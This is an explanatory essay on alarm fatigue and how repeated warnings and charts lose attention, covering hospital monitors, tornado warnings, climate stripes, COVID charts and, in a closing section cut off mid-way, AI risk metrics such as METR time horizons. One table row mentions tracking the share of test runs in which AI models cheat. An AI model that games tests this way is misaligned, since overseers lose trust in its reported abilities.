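Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants rated climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19. Because they followed the same people, this is stronger evidence than two separate polls. But the second survey came after the first peak of the pandemic, so it could have missed a brief dip in concern in March or April 2020.

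Matthew Sisco and colleagues, including Weber, distinguished worry from attention. People who became more worried about COVID-19 did not worry less about climate change, and the two worries tended to rise together. But people paid less attention to climate change when they paid more to the pandemic. The researchers therefore proposed a "finite pool of attention" rather than a finite pool of worry.

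If that is right, an indicator can disappear from the news without people becoming less concerned about the danger. But even worried people won't know when the danger gets worse if they never see new figures.

In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, which surveyed people in 48 countries and territories, 40% said they sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017. Of those who avoided it, 39% said it worsened their mood, 31% felt worn out by the amount of news, and 20% felt there was nothing they could do with the information. The first two reasons sound more like weariness than numbness, and the third resembles the feeling of ineffectiveness that Västfjäll and colleagues found among donors.

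General news avoidance may have little to do with temperature records. Reuters Institute's *Climate change and news audiences report 2025* (2025) describes public attitudes and engagement on climate in eight countries as stagnating. MeCCO's count of climate coverage fell by 14% in the same year. The two sources cover different countries and measure different things, but together they give some reason to doubt that editors cut climate coverage only because readers had lost interest.

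## What repeated alarms do to trust and response

An alarm is meant to prompt immediate action, unlike a temperature record, which only informs people about the climate. A tornado siren means people should take shelter, and a beep from a hospital monitor means a nurse should check the patient. Researchers can therefore measure whether people acted and how long they took, which is much harder with a death toll. An alarm can also be false, because the danger it signals may not exist.

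Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to warnings after many earlier ones required no action. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast, the noise may stop startling the people in the house after a few weeks. This is habituation to the signal itself. They may also distrust the alarm because they have learned that it usually means toast. A different sound might startle them again, but they would soon distrust that too unless the alarm stopped reacting to toast.

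### How often an alarm is right

Distrusting an alarm can be reasonable. The share of alarms that are real depends on three numbers. The base rate, b, is how often the danger is present. The hit rate, h, is the share of dangers that set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of safe occasions on which it goes off.

share of alarms that are real = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose 10 of 1,000 occasions are dangerous, a base rate of 1%. A detector with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate catches nine of the 10, but it also raises an alarm on 99 of the 990 safe occasions. Only nine of the 108 alarms, or about 8%, are real, even though the detector is right on 90% of occasions.

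| Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 0.9% |

When a danger is very rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Cutting false alarms greatly increases the share of alarms that are real, while catching every danger hardly changes it.

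Whether to respond also depends on what is at stake. If 8% of alarms are real, responding is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent in a real emergency is more than 12.5 times the burden of responding. Spending fifteen minutes in a basement to avoid being killed easily passes that test, but evacuating a city might not.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) describes experimental research in which people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was, rather than in an all-or-nothing way. This is usually a poor compromise, because someone who answers a random 8% of alarms when 8% are real will miss about 92% of the real ones. If the alarms all look alike, it makes more sense to answer all of them or none.

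### Monitors in hospitals

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood pressure leaves a set range. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports a total of 2.56 million monitor alarms for 461 adults in five intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but the audible ones came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

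Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even a patient brushing their teeth could set one off. Many true alarms didn't require action either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heartbeat, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Drew and colleagues also describe a patient's death that received wide press coverage in 2010. The monitor had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. If the staff's account is accurate, habituation seems a more likely explanation than distrust, because a nurse who hears an alarm and dismisses it may well remember doing so.

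Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours to measure alarm fatigue directly (*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*). They called an alarm actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. Only 12.9% of alarms in intensive care and 1.0% on a general ward were actionable. When a potentially critical alarm sounded while no staff were in the room, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. The table shows the response times from their statistical model.

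| Non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours may simply be busier.

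In the unmodelled ward data, the median response took 8.3 minutes after 80 or more recent alarms, slightly less than the 9.8 minutes after the fewest. But the slowest quarter of responses took at least 57.6 minutes in the highest group, compared with 17.8 minutes in the lowest. So nurses with many recent alarms still answered many of them as quickly, but left others much longer. If nurses had become less sensitive to the sound, all the responses would presumably have slowed. This looks more like nurses deciding which alarms could wait, although the highest group included only 58 alarms.

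A larger study at the same hospital supports that reading. In *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia describes how researchers filmed 100 patients and 38 nurses for 551 hours. Nurses took an average of seven minutes to respond, but less than one minute when the alarm was actionable. They responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, and more slowly when a family member was with the patient. Christopher Bonafide, who led the study, takes the quick responses as a sign that the nurses were very good at predicting which alarms mattered.

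If the larger study used the same definition as the earlier one, an alarm could count as actionable because a nurse arrived in time to act on it, and a brief problem that cleared up before anyone came might count as non-actionable. That would make responses to actionable alarms look faster, though probably not by enough to explain the whole gap between one minute and seven.

Nurses also got a little slower with each hour of their shift. Selection alone doesn't explain this, but ordinary tiredness might. There is only weak evidence that the effects of exposure build up over longer periods. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses in Germany, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, but a survey this small could easily have missed a moderate difference.

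Selectively ignoring alarms can go wrong even when a nurse is right that the earlier ones meant nothing, because silencing the monitor also silences later alarms. In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, one nurse said they would silence an alarm without checking when it kept sounding for a patient who had been there for days. Another described a patient whose blood pressure dropped suddenly while a colleague's back was turned. Nobody noticed in time because someone had silenced the blood pressure alarm. The patient survived but did not recover well.

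### Security warnings on a computer

Hospital nurses hear the same alarms repeatedly and also learn that most are unimportant, so it is hard to separate habituation from distrust. Laboratory brain imaging makes the two easier to separate, because people can see a warning many times without finding out whether it was true.

In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (2020), Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues scanned 22 people while showing them pictures of computer screens for three seconds each. Twenty pictures were security warnings, such as a message that a virus scanner had found a trojan, and another twenty showed ordinary software such as Microsoft Word. Each of these appeared six times in random order, mixed with other pictures that appeared only once. Participants pressed a key to say whether they commonly saw such a screen.

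Activity changed with repetition in 15 brain regions. In 13 of them it fell roughly steadily over the six viewings. In the other two it rose, which the researchers interpret as a sign of mind-wandering. Some regions responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary software, including the anterior insula, which other research links to the anticipation of bad events. But in those regions the response to warnings fell about as much as the response to a picture of a spreadsheet, so the threatening content did not protect the warnings from habituation.

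The warnings shown in the scanner could not turn out to be right or wrong about a virus, so false alarms during the experiment can't explain the decline. The decline may still involve expectation. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain responds less to a repeated image because the relevant cells are tired or because it has predicted the image. If prediction is the cause, habituation is much like people's fading surprise at temperature records.

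The participants also knew that the warnings were only pictures, and saw all six showings within about a quarter of an hour. A real warning interrupts someone who is trying to do something else. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of this research, describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Some of that drop is harmless, because people don't need 15 seconds to recognise a message they have already read. The drop becomes a problem when the wording or the danger has changed and the user still dismisses the message in two seconds.

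If habituation is the problem, varying a warning's appearance should help it hold attention, but the change may have to be large. *When information security depends on font size* cites work by Anderson, Vance and colleagues suggesting that people can be habituated to a warning they have never seen because it resembles notifications they see all the time. Similarly, a new risk indicator that looks like every other dashboard could have less effect from its first reading. A new design would also not help with users who ignore warnings because earlier ones were wrong.

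### Tornado warnings and the boy who cried wolf

Tornado warnings are a harder test of distrust, because ignoring a real one can be fatal. The US National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado is observed in the warned area during the warned period. Its "false-alarm ratio" is the share of warnings that are false. This differs from the false-alarm rate in the formula above. In the worked example, the rate was 10% but the ratio was 92%. The ratio for US tornado warnings is about 75%.

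Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods. But the study did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

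For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 residents of places that had recently had a tornado or a warning and asked what they had done. They covered 17 events between 2008 and 2010 and completed the interviews within a month of each event. People were less likely to act in counties with higher false-alarm ratios. In their model, a ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

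The residents did not seem to know that their warnings were unreliable. When asked how often false alarms happened in their area, 65% chose 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the true ratio in most of the counties was above 50%. Their answers did not predict whether they acted, though we would expect the perceived ratio to matter more than the true one if distrust came from people's conscious judgement of how often warnings are wrong.

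The county figures may reflect something other than the effect of repeated alarms. The study compared only 17 events, ranging from false alarms to violent tornadoes, and the model did not account for storm strength. Each county's ratio also included the year of the event itself, so a warning that turned out to be false would have raised the ratio while giving residents less reason to shelter, since no tornado appeared. Only 11% of the sampled households took part, and 31% of the participants were over 65. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution.

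Lim and colleagues found no such effect in online surveys of 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states in 2016. On average, participants guessed that 39% of tornado warnings in their area were false. The actual average for their counties was about 87%, and roughly 30% lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false. Neither the actual share of false warnings nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had acted on a past warning. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who take warnings seriously also notice the false ones.

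After a false alarm, 44% of participants said they would be more critical of future warnings, but 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. They mostly felt relief and gratitude, and hardly any more anger than during the warning. To explain why they had not acted in the past, 459 people said they had not believed the alert was accurate, and 1,341 said they had not thought the storm was a threat.

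These surveys depend on people's memories of events that could have happened years earlier, and it is easy to tell a researcher that you will listen next time. The casualty data don't rely on memories or stated intentions, and they cover far more tornadoes than Trainor's 17 events, so they are probably the best evidence that false alarms do some harm. The surveys suggest that most people have only a vague idea of how often warnings are wrong, which is good reason to doubt the usual explanation that the public keeps track of forecasters' mistakes and trusts them less as a result.

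Local experience may matter more than a county's average. After the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, the National Weather Service found that frequent sirens had left many residents "desensitized or complacent", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. This could be habituation as much as distrust, because people hear a siren even if they never learn how the storm turned out.

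Joplin was one reason forecasters tried to issue fewer false alarms. Between 2011 and 2015, the national false-alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70%, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about fell from 75% to 58%. The small change in the ratio understates the reduction in false alarms. If each correct warning covers one tornado, the figures imply about 203 false alarms for every 100 tornadoes in 2011 and about 135 in 2015. People therefore received a third fewer false alarms, but 17 more tornadoes in every hundred arrived without a warning.

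Trainor and colleagues report that *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to respond in future. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties by about the same amount, and concluded that forecasters could not save lives by reducing one kind of error at the expense of the other.

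### The colour-coded terrorism scale

An official warning level can stay in place for years, whereas a tornado warning ends within the hour. In 2002 the US government introduced a terrorism alert scale with five colours, from green for a low risk to red for a severe one. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. Someone who saw the level at an airport every month learned nothing new and had no obvious way to act on it.

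The Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level* argues that the difference between yellow and orange meant little to the public. This problem is separate from false alarms. A tornado warning is wrong if no tornado comes, but nobody could tell afterwards whether a yellow month should have been blue. People could still get used to the colour or dismiss it as meaningless.

The Department of Homeland Security replaced the scale in 2011 with the National Terrorism Advisory System. At first it had only two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that was also specific and impending. Each alert was to include a summary of the threat and steps people could take. According to Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*, alerts also carry an expected expiry date, though the Secretary can extend, amend or cancel them before then.

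Alerts in the new system have an expiry date, so they lapse unless officials decide to renew them. Under the colour scale, the level stayed up until an official decided to lower it, and that official would have faced blame if an attack followed. Officials may still renew alerts out of caution, which would leave the public with a permanent warning again, but each renewal is a chance to explain what has changed. This argument is based on the system's design and doesn't show whether people respond more strongly to an alert with an end date.

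### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock has no expiry date and asks for no particular action from the public, so it is closer to a count than to an alarm. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists created it in 1947 to show how close humanity is to destroying itself, with midnight standing for catastrophe. The group announced the latest setting on 27 January in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) reports that the hands moved forward four seconds, to the closest they have ever been to midnight, and lists expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, AI and disinformation among the reasons.

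Unlike a running total, the clock has an endpoint, and its keepers have little room left before they reach it. The clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight at the end of the Cold War, and about 92% of that distance has gone. Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026) notes that the group has changed from counting minutes to counting seconds. If it moved the hands four seconds closer every year, they would reach midnight in about 21 years. It could keep them short of midnight indefinitely by making each move smaller, but then a growing danger would produce ever smaller changes on the dial.

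The clock can also be accused of crying wolf, since it has stood near midnight for decades without the catastrophe happening. But a long run without disaster is weak evidence of safety, as it was with the safe shuttle flights before Challenger. Even with a 1% chance of catastrophe every year since 1947, there would be a 45% chance of reaching 2026 without one. The clock's settings aren't probabilities, however, so nobody can check whether they have been too alarming.

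News organisations still report the clock's moves, as they did in January. This suggests that the moves have some news value left, but it doesn't show whether readers found 85 seconds more worrying than 89. To find out, researchers would need comparable figures for searches, coverage or worry after each announcement, and would have to allow for the wars and other events that prompted the move. The keepers can also turn the clock back if the danger falls, which isn't possible with a death toll. After so many announcements that midnight is closer than ever, a move backward would probably surprise people more than another four seconds forward.

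## Ways of showing a slow rise that people notice

Scientists who publish a temperature or a death toll can't choose when the figure changes, as the keepers of the Doomsday Clock can, but they can choose how to show it. People made thousands of charts of COVID-19 data during the pandemic, but researchers evaluated few of them, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Experiments show that the form of a chart can change how serious a danger looks. But most measured people's reactions right after one viewing, which is weak evidence of how they would react to the hundredth update.

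### A lake that stops freezing

Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, used to freeze hard enough for skating and now rarely does. Grace Liu, who studied its history as an undergraduate, told Grist that residents had noticed the change but didn't necessarily connect it to the climate. She then tested whether warming looks more serious to people when they see yes-or-no facts, such as whether a lake froze, than when they see temperatures.

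Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, told people about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on its lake. One group saw a chart of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw a chart of whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the data so that the trend was equally strong in both charts. Participants rated the impact of climate change on the town from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.5 for the lake chart and 6.6 for the temperature chart, according to SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*.

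Across 799 people, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. If ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 61% chance that someone who saw the lake chart would give a higher rating than someone who saw the temperatures. The lake group also thought the temperature had risen more, although it had seen no temperatures. The result was similar with real data from five lakes (7.8 against 6.7), and it held when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures.

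Liu and colleagues think yes-or-no data create the illusion of a sudden shift. To see how this could happen, suppose a lake freezes whenever the average winter temperature is below 0 °C. The expected average rises by 0.03 °C a year, and individual winters vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 °C.

| Year | Expected winter average | Chance that the lake freezes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 °C | 88% |
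| 20 | −0.6 °C | 73% |
| 40 | 0 °C | 50% |
| 60 | +0.6 °C | 27% |
| 80 | +1.2 °C | 12% |
| 160 | +3.6 °C | 0.02% |

The chance of freezing falls smoothly, but the chart shows each winter only as a yes or a no. A viewer sees mostly frozen winters on the left and mostly unfrozen ones on the right, which look like two separate periods.

Computational modelling supported this explanation. The researchers also ran follow-up experiments with 398 people, asking whether they saw a point where the pattern clearly changed. Of those shown the lake data, 73% saw one, compared with 56% of those shown temperatures, and the lake group agreed more closely on the year. In both groups, people who saw such a point rated the impact of climate change higher. That fits the explanation, but people who already thought the impact was large may have been more likely to see a change point.

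Lake freezing also means something different to people than temperature does, because a town loses its skating when the lake doesn't freeze. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account of the work, acknowledges that emotional connection and reduced mental effort could also contribute. Showing the same temperatures both as a line and as years above or below a cut-off would separate the effect of the data's form from the effect of its subject.

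People who rate the impact of climate change as high may still lose interest or do nothing about it. The researchers left the question of whether people act to future work. Co-author Rachit Dubey told Grist that seeing compelling visuals more often could keep climate change on people's minds. That may be true, but the brain-imaging study of computer security warnings found that the response to even a threatening image weakens with repetition.

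The yes-or-no display also stops working if the danger keeps growing. In the example, the first 80 years of warming cut the chance of freezing from 88% to 12%. The next 80 years bring just as much warming, but the chart would show unfrozen winters almost every year.

### What other displays offer

Publishers have several other ways to make a gradual change easier to see, and each gives up some information or accuracy.

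| Display | Problem it might counter | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no data | Moving reference level | Hides the size of the change |
| Fixed reference period | Moving reference level | The choice of period affects how large the change looks |
| Linear axis | Weak feeling for large numbers | Makes early exponential growth look flat |
| Logarithmic axis | Underestimating exponential growth | Makes large increases look small |
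| Running total | Loss of concern when a rate dips | Stays high after the danger has passed |
| Round-number threshold | Lack of news value | Exaggerates the difference between values on either side |
| Familiar comparison | Weak feeling for abstract numbers | Matches the danger in some respects only |
| Individual story | Psychic numbing | One case may not be typical |

### Climate stripes and a fixed reference period

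If people's sense of normal shifts every few years, a publisher can still compare each new figure with a fixed baseline. The "climate stripes", designed by the climate scientist Ed Hawkins, show each year as a vertical stripe, blue if it was cooler than the 1961–2010 average and red if it was warmer, with darker shades for bigger differences. Because the baseline doesn't move, recent years stay dark red even as people get used to the heat.

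Dubey told Grist that the lake experiments explain why the stripes resonate with people, since the stripes turn a gradual trend into something close to a yes-or-no image. But in *Know Your Stripes?*, Dawson, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found little sign that the stripes make people more concerned. They showed 315 British adults the usual stripes, a yellow-and-purple version or no stripes. The groups did not differ significantly in how risky they thought climate change was, how they felt about it or how much of a government budget they would spend on it.

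People who saw stripes were slightly less willing to take steps such as flying less or voting for a party committed to limiting warming. Their willingness averaged 5.67 out of 10, compared with 6.23 for people who saw none. The difference was significant only in a one-tailed test, though it was clearer when the researchers accounted for other factors such as worldviews. The researchers suggest that the stripes may have made people feel helpless, that red may act as a stop signal, or that the chart may direct attention to the past.

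The stripes have no labels, and participants overestimated warming since 1850, giving an average of 6.8 °C when the true figure was about 1.1 °C. Among people who had never seen stripes before the study, those shown them estimated 7.5 °C and those not shown them estimated 5.9 °C. In a second study, a version with dates and temperatures led to more accurate estimates than the unlabelled stripes. That version also used bars of different heights, so the labels may not fully explain the improvement.

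Neither study tested the fixed reference period itself. Researchers could do that by showing one group how each year differs from 1961–2010 and another group how each year differs from the previous ten years.

### Why people underestimate exponential growth

When a figure grows exponentially, people tend to expect it to keep rising by about the same amount each period, so they badly underestimate where it will end up. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, measured it in 459 Swiss university students who were not studying science or technology. Each student answered one of four versions of a question about a country with 974 infections, without a calculator.

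| Information and question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases grow 26% a day. How many in 30 days? | About 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Cases double every 3 days. How many in 30 days? | About 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| Cases grow 26% a day. How long until 1 million? | 30 days | 30 days | 42% |
| Cases double every 3 days. How long until 1 million? | 30 days | 30 days | 21% |

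Adding 26% of the original 974 cases each day would give about 8,600 cases after 30 days, so the median answer of 15,000 is much closer to straight-line growth than to the correct figure. A month is an easy guess, which may have helped the students who estimated the time. But they also did well with slower growth, giving median answers of 90 and 80 days when the correct answer was about 80.

A doubling time is therefore a promising way to report a figure that grows exponentially, and it loses no accuracy as long as the growth rate stays the same. It would be a poor choice for a figure that rises by a constant amount, because a steady rise would look like a slowdown. An indicator that gains 10 points a year takes 10 years to double from 100 and 20 years to double from 200.

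Correcting the bias can also change people's views about policy. For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast told Americans in March 2020 that infections were doubling every three days and asked them to predict the number 15 days later. Some first estimated the number for four earlier dates, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who made a single guess, and they supported social distancing more strongly. The researchers measured that support once, in the same session, so they could not tell whether it lasted.

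### Linear and logarithmic axes

Growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a steepening curve on a linear axis and as a straight line on a logarithmic one. Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear axis but equal multiples on a logarithmic axis, where the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000.

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 Americans the country's death toll on either a linear or a logarithmic axis and asked in which of two weeks deaths had risen more. Their summary for general readers, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), gives the results. With the linear axis, 84% answered correctly. With the logarithmic axis, only 41% did, less than the 50% expected from guessing. People who saw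 the logarithmic chart also predicted a higher toll for the following week, 71,250 on average against 63,429 for those who saw the linear chart. The actual toll was 54,256.

The evidence that the axis changes attitudes is much weaker. In a direct comparison, the linear group was slightly more worried about the health crisis, but the difference was not significant at the usual level. The groups also did not differ significantly in their views on closing businesses, wearing masks or paying a tax to fund masks. Significant differences appeared only when the researchers adjusted for other answers, including how well people had understood the chart. Because the axis had affected those answers, adjusting for them can produce a misleading difference.

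In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) showed 2,500 Canadians a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart, and found no effect on attitudes. All three groups were about equally supportive of stay-at-home orders and expected restrictions on work to last about the same time. More than half of participants gave the orders the highest possible score, so support had little room to rise. The researchers also suggest that people had already seen so many charts of both kinds that one more made no difference. If so, other charts may also lose their effect after weeks of use.

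A linear axis can make early growth look harmless. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, gave 95 students in Lithuania invented infection data for three countries. When asked to read a value from the chart, 86% were right with the linear axis and 42% with the logarithmic one. But when asked which country's path a growing outbreak was likely to follow, 60% were right with the linear axis and 96% with the logarithmic one. A short lesson reduced the difficulties with both axes.

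These results suggest that the better axis depends on whether readers need to know the present value or where it is heading. For an indicator that rises at a constant pace, however, a linear axis is plainly better, because a logarithmic axis makes the rise appear to slow down.

### Running totals and rates

In *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022) showed 1,200 Californians the state's COVID-19 deaths as either a running total or weekly figures. Participants rated their own and others' risk before and after seeing the data. On a seven-point scale, ratings rose about a third of a point more among people who saw a running total than among those who saw weekly figures. Weekly figures had little effect on average.

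In the first experiment, the line for weekly figures sloped downward and the line for running totals sloped upward, so people may have been responding only to the direction of the line. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in December 2020, when both lines for California sloped upward. In both experiments, running totals made people think the risk was higher, while the effect of weekly figures varied.

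A running total can look more alarming than a rate even if people are less sensitive to further increases in it. The result from Padilla and colleagues therefore need not conflict with the finding that people perceive war casualties almost in proportion when they see deaths per day. Padilla and colleagues compared two charts of the same epidemic, while the casualty experiment compared wars of different sizes.

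For an infectious disease, the number of people currently infected is often a better guide to the danger than the number of new infections. It can keep rising after new infections have peaked, because people take time to recover. In *Interpreting time-series COVID data* (Harman, Weinhardt and colleagues, 2021), 551 young adults in the United States and Canada went through nine simulated weeks of an outbreak in a single session. New cases peaked in week three and active cases in week four. Among people who saw only new and resolved cases, average concern fell from 3.88 in week three to 3.14 in week four, when the danger was highest.

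Giving the number of active cases above the chart, or in a separate chart beside it, did not prevent the drop in concern and support for precautions. Both held up only when the researchers drew active cases on the same chart as new ones and added a table of the figures. Unlike a running total, the count of active cases falls when the danger passes, so it draws attention without misleading people later.

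### What a threshold adds and what it hides

A round-number threshold turns a gradual rise into an event with a date. Experiments support the idea that people find such thresholds meaningful. In *The Binary Bias*, Fisher and Keil (2018) studied 1,851 participants and found that people tend to divide continuous data into categories when they summarise evidence. This affected how they read common kinds of charts and made decisions about health, money and public policy.

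The same tendency could give people a false sense of safety. If 80 is the danger line, someone who sorts readings into "safe" and "dangerous" may treat 79 much like 40, and 81 much like 120. They would notice a rise mainly when it crossed 80. Fisher and Keil's experiments make this plausible, but testing it directly would mean asking people how safe they feel as an indicator approaches a line.

Passing a limit may also lead to fatalism, because people who have heard that it must not be passed may conclude that nothing can be done. People who saw climate stripes were less willing to act, but this is at most weak evidence of fatalism, since the stripes showed no limit and the researchers had other explanations. A survey of the same people before and after a limit is passed would be much better evidence.

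When warming crosses a threshold such as 1.5 °C, people who expected a disaster may also decide that the warning was exaggerated, because nothing special happens to the climate at exactly that point. The tornado surveys suggest that this reaction isn't inevitable, since most participants said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time. But a crossed threshold differs from a false alarm because the danger is still there, so people may feel less relief.

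Using several thresholds would create more events, but thresholds at every hundred would soon become routine. An indicator that grows 10% a year takes about seven years to go from 100 to 200 and only 13 months to go from 900 to 1,000. Thresholds at each doubling would stay about seven years apart, which might preserve their news value but would leave long gaps.

Thresholds may be more useful before they are crossed than after. The Swiss students were much better at judging how long a disease would take to reach a million cases than at judging how many cases there would be in a month. A publisher could therefore report the expected time until a threshold is crossed alongside the latest reading. The estimate would need a range, because a small change in the growth rate can greatly change the expected date.

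### Familiar comparisons and personal stories

The effect of an extra 2 °C on daily life is hard to imagine. *Understanding climate change from a global analysis of city analogues* addresses this by comparing a city's future climate with another city's present climate. Dubey, in *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*, recommends charts of local events such as white Christmases. The lake experiments partly test this approach, since a frozen lake is more familiar than an average temperature, but they can't show how much the familiarity contributed to the results.

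Comparisons can also make a growing danger look small. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, asked 122 people to predict the spread of a virus from its first 20 days. On a linear chart with room for a much larger outbreak, participants underestimated the faster-growing viruses more than they did on a chart scaled to the data. On a logarithmic chart, the range of the axis made no difference. So comparing a new danger with an old disaster may reassure people when the new one is growing fastest.

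A story about one person could give readers a face and scene that a statistic lacks, although the failed replications of the identified-victim effect are a reason for caution. *Designing narratives and data visuals in comic form for social influence* describes comics that combine stories with climate data. Readers rated one story 5.6 out of 7 for helping them understand long-term planning, but 4.3 for helping them understand resources. They seem to have understood the human theme better than the physical facts. These ratings are readers' own impressions, and a proper test would compare these readers with people who saw the data without a story.

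### The missing test of repeated viewing

Harman's experiment comes closest to following an indicator, because participants saw nine updates. But they saw them all in one sitting and the outbreak changed each time, so the effects of habituation and new information are hard to separate. Hutzler's participants also saw their 20 charts in one sitting, and the researchers randomised the order rather than studying how reactions changed.

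Dawson and colleagues suggest that climate stripes raise people's temperature estimates only at first viewing. Their evidence is thin, because only 16 people in the group shown no stripes had seen them before. Lammers and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which extra data points did not help people predict exponential growth. This suggests that publishing figures more often would not cure the bias by itself.

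Researchers could test these displays by sending everyone the same monthly figures for at least a year, with each person randomly assigned one form of display. They could record who opened each update, who remembered the latest reading and how worried people were, then compare how quickly each response faded with each display. The lake chart might do best in the first month and worst in the twelfth, because once a lake has stopped freezing, each new winter adds the same mark.

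## Whether AI risk numbers are already losing attention

Several organisations already publish figures on AI repeatedly, so signs of fatigue could show up in polls and news coverage without anyone running an experiment. But it is hard to decide which figure people might be tired of, because researchers have no agreed measure of AI risk and the available numbers measure quite different things.

| Kind of number | What it measures | How it moves |
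|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of task that a model can complete | Has grown exponentially |
| Test score | Share of questions that a model gets right | Rises towards 100%, then a harder test replaces it |
| Misbehaviour rate | Share of test runs in which a model cheats | Rises or falls with each new model |
| Incident count | Cases that companies or journalists report | Running total that only rises |
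| Expert probability | Researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe | Hardly moves between surveys |
| Symbolic clock | A panel's judgement of the danger | Moves when the panel decides |

### Time horizons

The best-known series comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

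log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log T

Here p is the model's chance of success, T is the time a person needs, and a and b are constants that METR chooses to fit that model's results. The time horizon is the value of T at which p is 50%. The left side is then zero, so log T = a / b.

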